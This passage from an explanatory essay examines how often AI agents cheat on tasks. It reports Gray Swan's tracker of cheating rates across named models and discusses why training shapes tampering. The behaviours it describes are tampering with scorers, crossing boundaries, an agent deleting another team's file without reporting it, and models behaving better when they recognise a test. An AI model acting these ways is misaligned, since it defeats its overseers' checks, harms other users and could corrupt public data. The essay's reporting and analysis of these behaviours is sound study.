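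When h is 26.1%, that is true for any q below 73.9%. A model that can't solve the task at all loses nothing by cheating. Similarly, the threat of missing a wellbeing target won't deter an optimizer that expects to miss it without tampering, so the penalty for tampering has to be worse than the penalty for missing the target.

### From 0.8% to 62.8% on the same scenarios

The widest measured differences come from a comparison that Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing in December 2026. Agents face 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, five times each, according to Faisal. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task, or crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

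Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a model's rate as the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with those Faisal reports.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
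| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a rate of 0.8% is only one run in 125. But the difference between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

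All the models had the same shortcuts available, so the shortcuts alone can't explain such a wide gap. But some models may have saved more effort by taking them. Honest work is harder for a less capable model, just as improving lives is harder for a poorer ministry, so the less capable model saves more effort by cheating. However, AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and concluded that training methods substantially shape the behavior. Its tests covered fewer models and a different kind of task, so capability could still explain part of Gray Swan's result.

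The most likely explanation is that whether a model tampers depends on its training as well as on how easy tampering is. Designers can apparently give a model something that works like a penalty for tampering, but they can also accidentally create something that works like a reward. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

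A low score on such a test may make a model look safer than it is, because the model might behave better when it recognizes the test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed an experiment was testing their loyalty to users and answered accordingly. Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

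Even a true tampering rate of 0.8% could be too high for a system that handles a wellbeing survey. If each task carried an independent 0.8% chance of tampering, the system would have a 98% chance of tampering at least once in 500 tasks (1 − 0.992^500). Most incidents might be trivial, but a single edit to the national data file could change the published average.

The rate could also be quite different on a survey. Developers can train a model to leave a test file alone because the rule is clear and a program can check whether the model followed it. Moving a cheerful question to the front of a questionnaire breaks no obvious rule, so a model trained never to falsify a record might still do it.
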